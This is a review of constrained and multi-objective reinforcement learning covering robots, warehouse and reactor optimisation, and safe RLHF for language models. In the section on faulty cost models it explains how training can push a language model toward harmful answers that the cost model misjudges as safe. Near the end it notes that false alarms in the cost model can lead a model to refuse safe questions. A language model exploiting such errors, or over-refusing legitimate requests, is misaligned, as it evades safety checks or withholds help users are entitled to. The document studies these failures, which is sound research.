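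Independent participants usually answer fewer questions. *CRED* (2026) recruited 25 people and asked each six questions per task about pairs of robot trajectories. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten reinforcement-learning users spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs and one for comparing groups. The sample was too small for statistically significant results.

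*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets people set a target and a strict limit for each objective, then adjust one of them after seeing some options. The paper tests the method on general multi-objective choices rather than reinforcement learning. Twenty-one online workers chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour. After two rounds, those adjusting targets and limits had found better options than those comparing pairs of options. On five-point scales, they rated the method more expressive (4.25 against 3.20) but more tiring (3.75 against 2.75).

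In a second test, one expert planned radiation treatment for three past cancer patients, with 30 minutes per plan. On a scale where the clinically approved plan scores 1, the expert averaged 1.11 by adjusting targets and limits and 0.80 by comparing pairs. In one case, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour with a bladder dose of 457.8 centigrays. The expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and a dose of 436.2 centigrays by adjusting targets and limits, but the best plan found by comparing pairs had 89.0% coverage and a dose of 556.3 centigrays. The gap is large, but only one expert was tested.

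### Learning a constraint from comparisons

Sometimes people can recognise unsafe behaviour but can't specify it as a constraint. One approach is to infer the constraint from expert demonstrations. If experienced drivers never take Route F even though it allows the most deliveries, the algorithm infers that a constraint rules it out. This requires many good demonstrations, and the drivers may have avoided F for a reason unrelated to safety.

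Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use comparisons instead. Their method, PbCRL, asks which of two runs is safer and whether each run is acceptable. It fits a cost $\hat C$ to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, using $u = -\hat C$. Because that model depends only on differences in utility, comparisons alone can't show where the limit lies. The second question places the limit at zero, through

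$$\mathbb{P}(\text{run is safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat C}}.$$

A cost model can rank runs and label them safe or unsafe correctly, yet still be wrong about whether the average cost is within the limit. Suppose the true limit is 20, nine runs in ten have a cost of 10, and the tenth is a crash with a cost of 150. The average is 24, so the policy is unsafe. A model that assigns −1 to the ordinary runs and 3 to the crash ranks and labels every run correctly, but its average is −0.6, which is below the learned limit of zero, so the policy appears safe.

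PbCRL therefore adds a "dead zone" that pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a margin $\delta$ instead of just above zero. If this raised the cost of the crash to 10, the learned average would be 0.1, which would correctly rule out the policy. Another term favors variation in the learned costs, which gives the policy a clearer learning signal. The method trains the cost model on recorded runs, then trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier while collecting a few more answers. During policy training, it also adjusts $\delta$ to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the labelled share.

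The table gives the return followed by the true cost on three simulated navigation tasks, averaged over five seeds. RLSF is an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe or unsafe.

| Task and limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5; 20.7 | 23.4; 18.5 | 24.3; 27.0 | 5.8; 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8; 36.2 | 3.2; 34.9 | 4.1; 41.9 | 1.1; 20.1 |
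| Button, 40 | 9.0; 38.3 | 8.7; 37.5 | 9.0; 50.8 | −2.0; 4.3 |

PbCRL stayed within the limit on average in all three, while the plain model exceeded it each time. PbCRL also met the limits on two driving tasks and on three locomotion tasks, where its returns were 10% to 13% below those of an agent that knew the true cost. When Li, Ruan and Geng set the same limit of 20 for every Safety Gymnasium task, PbCRL slightly exceeded it on two, with costs of 20.3 and 20.7.

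These tests were easier than learning from people. A program that knew the true costs answered all 20,000 questions without error. At the pace of *LEMUR*'s teachers, a person would need up to 50 hours to answer them. The recorded runs also came from an agent trained with the true costs, and a designer who needs PbCRL wouldn't have those costs.

A deeper limitation is that even error-free answers to both questions cannot always show whether a policy is safe. If the crash in the example cost 100 instead of 150, the average would be 19 and the policy would be safe, but the answers would be exactly the same. Choosing the size of the dead zone means assuming the missing information. A margin of 1 worked best of the four that Li, Ruan and Geng tried, but they could find this out only by checking against the true costs. Their convergence theorem also covers only the learned constraint, not the true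 one. A zero-violation method like CSTRL would have the same limitation if it used a learned cost, because its guarantee assumes that the cost signal is correct.

### What a limit costs

Even with a perfect measure of harm, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. The Lagrange multiplier can inform that decision. In the robot example with equal weights, the multiplier is 10, so raising the risk limit from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the best score from 5.5 to 5.6. The robot would drive F on 30% of days instead of 25%, and its averages would move from (4, 7) to (4.4, 6.8). Over many days, each additional collision would come with 40 more deliveries and 20 more units of battery use. An owner can judge that trade-off more easily than a multiplier of 10.

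The multiplier measures the gain per unit increase in the limit only near the current limit. If the owner raised the limit from 0.05 to 0.30, a constant multiplier of 10 would give a gain of 2.5, but the actual gain is 1.5, because the robot already drives F every day once the limit reaches 0.20. The multiplier can also differ between raising the limit and lowering it. With three quarters of the weight on deliveries, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 gains about 0.22 points, while lowering it to 0.04 loses 0.35. A training algorithm may then report any multiplier between 21.7 and 35.

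Chen, Truong and colleagues tested a feature that slightly relaxes one strict limit and looks for options that do much better on another objective. Participants who had this feature stopped searching sooner after a good option appeared, which the researchers interpret as greater confidence.

Comparing multipliers can also reveal inconsistent limits. Suppose two robots each have a limit of 0.05, with multipliers of 10 and 30 on the same scoring scale. Lowering the first robot's limit by 0.01 and raising the second's by the same amount would increase the total score by about 0.2 without changing the total risk. But it would also expose residents of the second robot's neighbourhood to more collisions, and they may gain nothing from the deliveries. The multiplier measures what the owner gives up for safety and leaves out the harm to the person who is hit, so it can't justify a limit by itself.

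### When people disagree

Suppose one owner of the robot cares only about deliveries and another only about battery. If they alternate Routes M and S daily, the robot averages (4, 5.5). The mixture at (4, 7) makes as many deliveries and saves more battery, but doubles the collision risk from 0.025 to the full 0.05. A learned front can thus show compromises that neither owner would have proposed, but it can't settle a dispute about the limit itself. If one owner insists on a risk of at most 0.01 and both must agree, the most deliveries the robot can average falls from six, with Route M every day, to three, with Route P every day at a risk of exactly 0.01.

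*LEMUR* preserves disagreements between people by learning a separate reward for each person and a set of policies that balance those rewards. In its simulations, an agent trained on everyone's pooled answers and one trained on the average of the separate rewards both made little progress. However, the evaluation gave each person whichever of *LEMUR*'s six policies was best for them. This suits a product that each user can configure, but people who share one robot still have to agree on a policy.

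A group can also agree on a fairness rule first. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique et al., 2026) learns from comparisons based on such a rule, then trains one policy to maximise it. If people disagree about the rule too, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim et al.) offers a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every rule in a family ranging from maximising the average outcome to maximising the worst-off person's outcome.

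None of these methods can account for an objective that nobody included. Mixtures of F and S dominate Route P, so a learner may discard it. If the owner later learns that P is the only route that avoids a hospital at night, P may belong on the Pareto front. Deschamps and colleagues expect new objectives like this to arise as social values evolve. They knew of no work on reward vectors that can gain entries over time.

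### Should moral requirements enter a trade-off?

Deschamps and colleagues distinguish preferences, which a user may set, from norms such as traffic law, which apply whatever the user wants. If a system treats a norm as just another weighted objective, a large enough gain in speed or money can outweigh it. This is the main argument for keeping some requirements out of the trade-off, and it fits duty-based ethics, in which some acts are wrong regardless of their outcomes. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have less reason to treat any requirement as absolute.

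Fixed rules can conflict. In an unavoidable accident, a car may be unable to protect both its passengers and a pedestrian. If both protections are absolute, no action is permissible, and the designer has to rank or weigh them. Leaving the choice to an algorithm doesn't avoid this judgement, because the result may then depend on the units of the costs, as with the robot's conflicting limits on deliveries and risk.

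Some methods combine the two approaches. MORAL, which Deschamps and colleagues review, learns several rewards from expert demonstrations and then weighs them according to a user's preferences. In experiments, even a hostile user couldn't teach the agent behaviour that the experts had actively avoided in their demonstrations, though there is no formal proof of this.

A limit on average cost only partly removes a requirement from the trade-off, because the agent can still cause harm up to the limit in exchange for more reward. An owner who believes that no number of deliveries can justify a collision needs the cost limit to hold with probability one, and therefore needs Route S.

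## What has been achieved in industry, on robots and in language models?

In industry, limits often come from equipment, staffing or regulation, so engineers can usually express them as numbers. It is harder to show that a method that works on small problems will also work in a warehouse or a reactor. Engineers can rarely try a new policy there first, so they mostly test in simulators.

### Moving stock in a warehouse

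In Amazon's newer warehouses, people and robots move items between containers called totes, and each emptied tote makes room for new stock. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, trained a policy to empty as many totes per hour as possible under four limits:

- at most 950 large totes on the floor
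- at least one tote being emptied for every two being filled
- at most 150 totes waiting at stations staffed by people
- at most 750 totes waiting at robot stations

The policy goes through the totes one at a time, either ignoring each one or sending it to a person or a robot to be emptied or filled. Training runs for 20 rounds. In each round, a neural network learns a good policy for the current Lagrange multipliers, and the usual primal-dual step then updates the multipliers.

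In theory, only the average of the policies from all rounds comes close to meeting the limits. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that strays into a hazard on the left under one policy and on the right under another. The deviations cancel, so the average looks safe although neither policy is. In the warehouse simulator, however, each of 20 training runs produced at least one individual policy that met all four limits. The table compares one of these policies with other methods.

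| Method | Totes emptied per hour | Totes waiting at staffed stations (limit 150) | All limits met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multipliers | 20.5 | 67 | yes |
| Hand-written rule | 9.1 | 76 | yes |
| Multipliers updated during learning | 3.2 | 104 | yes |
| Fixed penalties | 7.5 | 367 | no |
| Fixed weights | 0 | 645 | no |
| No limits | 61.8 | 713 | no |

The learned policy met the limits and emptied 2.3 times as many totes as the hand-written rule, which was the best of the other methods that met them. Both methods that used fixed weights or penalties overloaded the staffed stations, which fits the earlier argument that a good penalty is hard to guess.

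The learned policy is probably far from the best one possible. It used less than half of the allowance at the staffed stations and had room under the other three limits. Using the policy trained without limits in about 13% of runs and the learned policy in the rest would empty about 25.8 totes per hour and meet all four limits on average. The best throughput possible under limits on averages must therefore be at least that high. No manager would want this mixture, though, because more than 700 totes would be waiting at the staffed stations in some runs.

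Despite the paper's title, the method optimizes only throughput and puts limits on the other objectives. It returns a policy for one set of limits, so a manager would have to retrain with different limits to see how throughput trades off against staffing. The simulator is set up with real operational data but leaves out physical details, and Sengupta and colleagues suggest a controlled pilot before full-scale use.

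### Loading nuclear fuel

Nuclear fuel loading has several objectives to optimise as well as limits to meet. A pressurised water reactor holds about 100 to more than 200 fuel assemblies. At each refuelling, engineers choose which fresh assemblies to add and where to place every assembly, fresh or used. Seurin and Shirvan (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Pressurized Water Reactor Optimization*, looked for arrangements that let the reactor run for a long time before the next refuelling and have a low peaking factor, which measures how unevenly the fuel rods share the power. A second version added low average enrichment as a third objective. The limits applied to the highest local power, the boron concentration in the cooling water and the energy drawn from the most heavily used fuel.

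PEARL trains one policy that proposes complete arrangements, and a physics program calculates how each would perform. In the main version, the policy first earns reward for reducing violations of the limits. Once an arrangement meets the limits, its reward depends on how it ranks against the best ones found so far. An arrangement that meets the limits always ranks above one that doesn't, so the final comparison is only among safe arrangements, as in the definition of the safe Pareto front.

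Safety is easier to ensure here than in the warehouse, because a bad proposal wastes only computing time and the physics program gives definite values for each arrangement. Engineers can therefore check the arrangement they intend to use against every limit, rather than rely on an average.

Each method tried 50,000 arrangements. The comparison was with NSGA-III, a widely used evolutionary algorithm.

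| Problem | Method | Arrangements within the limits | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives | PEARL, four versions | 27,115 to 31,039 | 2.30 to 2.54 |
| Two objectives | NSGA-III | 201 | 0.95 |
| Three objectives | PEARL, four versions | 25,662 to 31,002 | 1.35 to 2.22 |
| Three objectives | NSGA-III | 157 | 0.27 |

Finding many safe arrangements does not guarantee a good Pareto front. On the three-objective problem, one version of PEARL found 30,934 safe arrangements, but its front had a hypervolume of 1.35, while another version found 26,699 and reached 2.13. The reactor results also come from one run per method, and Seurin and Shirvan call for a fuller statistical analysis.

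Comparing the searches also suggests that the limits shorten the run by roughly two weeks. The best arrangement found without them ran for 528 days at a peaking factor of 1.42, while the best one found with them ran for 513 days at almost the same peaking factor. Neither arrangement has been proven optimal.

### From simulators to machines

In earlier work on the same reactor problem, Seurin and Shirvan optimized a single objective, the cost of electricity, and added penalties for broken limits. The table compares both reactor studies with the warehouse and three cases from earlier sections: Park and colleagues' building, Wendl and colleagues' race car, and Mestres and colleagues' drone.

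| Application | Free objectives | How the limits entered | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, earlier work | 1 | penalties | simulation |
| Reactor fuel, PEARL | 2 or 3 | safe arrangements rank first | simulation |
| Warehouse totes | 1 | learned multipliers | simulation |
| Building heating | 3 | learned multiplier | simulation |
| Race car | 1 | switch to a cautious policy | real car |
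| Drone | 1 | limit on the chance of a violation | real drone |

In these cases, the tests with several free objectives and enforced limits ran in simulators, while the tests on real machines had one objective. The race car and drone tests show that a limit can hold despite delays and imperfect models of the world, but not whether an owner could safely switch between policies on a Pareto front on a real machine.

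### Helpful and harmless language models

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response can count as a single action. The usual way to train one on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The language model $\pi$ then learns to maximise

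$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $R$ the learned reward. The second term penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training. Without it, the quality of the responses tends to fall.

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime is harmless but unhelpful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, with zero as the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

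They originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The designer sets $d$, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared the models directly, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.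 With those differences, it would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

In a separate test, they replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. This doesn't mean that no fixed weight could work. If the model could represent any policy, the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would break the ties that troubled the delivery robot, and the best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ would be unique:

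$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The right fixed weight would then give the right policy, but it might have to be set very precisely. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible responses. The first has a reward of 1 and the second 0, but the limit allows the first at most 30% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference model that already uses the first response 30% of the time, the right weight is 1. A weight of 0.9 would raise the first response's share to 76%.

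Three later papers, all from 2025, modify Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* extends it to models that also take images, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty, and *SafeDPO* replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

### Letting users choose the trade-off

Safe RLHF produces one model for one limit, while other methods cover a range of trade-offs. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one copy of a model for each reward and averages the copies' parameters in proportions that the user chooses. The averaged model can be a useful compromise between the rewards when the copies started from the same pretrained model.

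A single model can also take the preference vector as an input. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trained Alpaca-7B this way for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its Pareto front covered a larger area than those of the competing methods, and giving one quality a higher weight clearly raised its scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

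On a Pareto front of this kind, harmlessness is an ordinary objective, so a user who gives it little weight gets a more harmful model. To make harmlessness a norm, as Deschamps and colleagues use the term, the developer would have to set a limit that users can't change.

Li, Ju and Shroff's formulation allows this. Users choose weights $w_k$ for the free objectives, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and the developer sets a limit for each safety requirement:

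$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k w_k R_k(x,y)\Bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_j(x,y)] \le \tau_j \;\text{ for every } j.$$

Even an exact solution may not be safe Pareto-optimal for the free objectives alone. If one response is more helpful, more concise and safer than another, the trained model still gives the worse one some probability because the reference model did. Developers accept this loss because the learned rewards become less reliable as the model moves away from the responses that people rated.

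The paper's main contribution is a steadier way to adjust the multipliers. The ordinary rule uses the current excess cost $g_t$, while the new one uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which extrapolates the latest change by one step. If the excess has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, the new rule uses 0.1. Over many rounds, the added differences $g_t - g_{t-1}$ cancel except for the first and latest values, so the rule works much like the proportional term in Stooke and colleagues' PID method, although in the experiment it changes the logarithm of the multiplier.

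Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the final policy converges to the best safe one if the model can represent any policy, so there is no need to average policies from different rounds. For a neural network, they prove only that the final policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

Their experiment is narrower than the formulation, since it has only one reward and one cost. They trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The new rule met the safety limit and scored better on both reward and safety than the ordinary one. However, they chose large step sizes that make the ordinary rule unstable. The result therefore shows that the new rule works better with poor settings, but not that a well-tuned multiplier would do worse. It also doesn't show how well a model keeps to the limit when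 users change their preferences.

### When the cost model is wrong

Safe RLHF relies on a cost model to estimate the harmfulness of a response, which can't be measured as directly as the number of totes waiting at a warehouse station. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. It agreed with the annotators on which of two responses was more harmful 70.44% of the time. The annotators' own agreement rate on safety was 66.53%.

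Training favors responses with high reward and low estimated cost, and some of these have a low estimate only because the cost model is wrong. Such errors don't cancel in an average the way random errors partly would. Suppose that 1% of the original model's responses are harmful but the cost model mistakes them for safe, and that they score 0.5 higher on reward than the others, which all have the same reward and cost. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy multiplies their odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises their share from 1% to 60%.

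This cost model would have been right about 99% of responses before training but wrong about most responses after it, and the estimated average cost would still be within the limit. A larger $\beta$ reduces the problem by keeping the language model closer to the original, but leaves less room for improvement.

Repeated data collection is a partial remedy. Dai and colleagues gathered new ratings in each round so that the next cost model could learn from the newly trained language model's responses. The cost models separated safe from harmful responses with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The test data also changed, so accuracy may have dropped because the later responses were harder to judge. People labelled the final model's responses, so the fall in harmful answers to 2.45% is stronger evidence of safety than a low estimated cost.

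Many later experiments lack that check. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still took its reward and cost from models released with Safe RLHF, as Li, Ju and Shroff did. Reusing these models makes papers easier to compare, but an error in the cost model can affect all their results in the same way.

Whether a model meets a limit on average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −4 on ordinary prompts and 6 on dangerous ones. If 20% of prompts are dangerous, the overall average is −2 and the model meets a limit of zero. If half are dangerous, the average is 1 and the same model exceeds the limit. Users seeking harmful answers can deliberately raise the share of dangerous prompts.

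### Testing the limit

A model's average cost on a sample of responses may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore test the trained model on prompts held back from training. Their method, HC-RLHF, computes an upper bound on the model's average estimated cost, the same kind of bound that Berducci and Grosu used for robot policies, and accepts the model only if the bound is within the limit. If the model fails, the method returns no model and the developer can keep the old one. Training aims for a stricter limit than the test, which makes failure less likely.

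Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of the method returning a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the average in the test follows a normal distribution and that the mix of prompts is the same in deployment as in the test. The printed algorithm mistakenly compares the bound with zero even if the developer has set a stricter limit. For the guarantee to hold in that case, the algorithm must compare the bound with the stricter limit.

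In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, none of the returned models broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, that would happen only about 4% of the time. But every trained model passed the test, so these trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

Another experiment trained a model with 3 billion parameters under five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, but there was only one trial for each limit. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts and preferred HC-RLHF by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness.

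The guarantee applies only to the learned cost, whose meaning is less clear than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to place the boundary between safe and harmful responses at zero. As with PbCRL, comparisons can't fix that boundary. The model would fit them equally well if 5 were added to every cost, but a language model with an average cost of −3 would then fail the test. Passing at a limit of zero therefore doesn't show how many responses people would call harmful. Measuring that would require people to label at least a sample of the new model's responses for safety.

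### A limit on every response

A model can also meet a limit on average cost while giving some harmful answers, if very safe answers offset them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. RAD, a 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, addresses the problem by constraining the distribution of costs as well as its average.

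Peng and colleagues return to Dai and colleagues' original goal, a cost of at most zero for every response. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max\{C(x,y), 0\}$ before averaging. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer offsets the harmful one. In each round, RePO trains on the new responses that are safe for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus a multiplier times the cost.

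One experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to individual examples in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example responses.

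RePO can't meet its limit exactly. A language model normally gives every possible response, including harmful ones, a nonzero probability, so the average of $\max\{C, 0\}$ stays above zero and the ideal multiplier is infinite. Peng and colleagues therefore aim for safety on nearly all prompts.

RePO also depends on the cost model, whose false alarms may do more harm than they would under a limit on average cost. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmless medical answer a cost of 2, a limit on the average can still be met as long as other responses are safe enough. RePO penalises the answer regardless, so the language model may learn to refuse questions that it could have answered safely.
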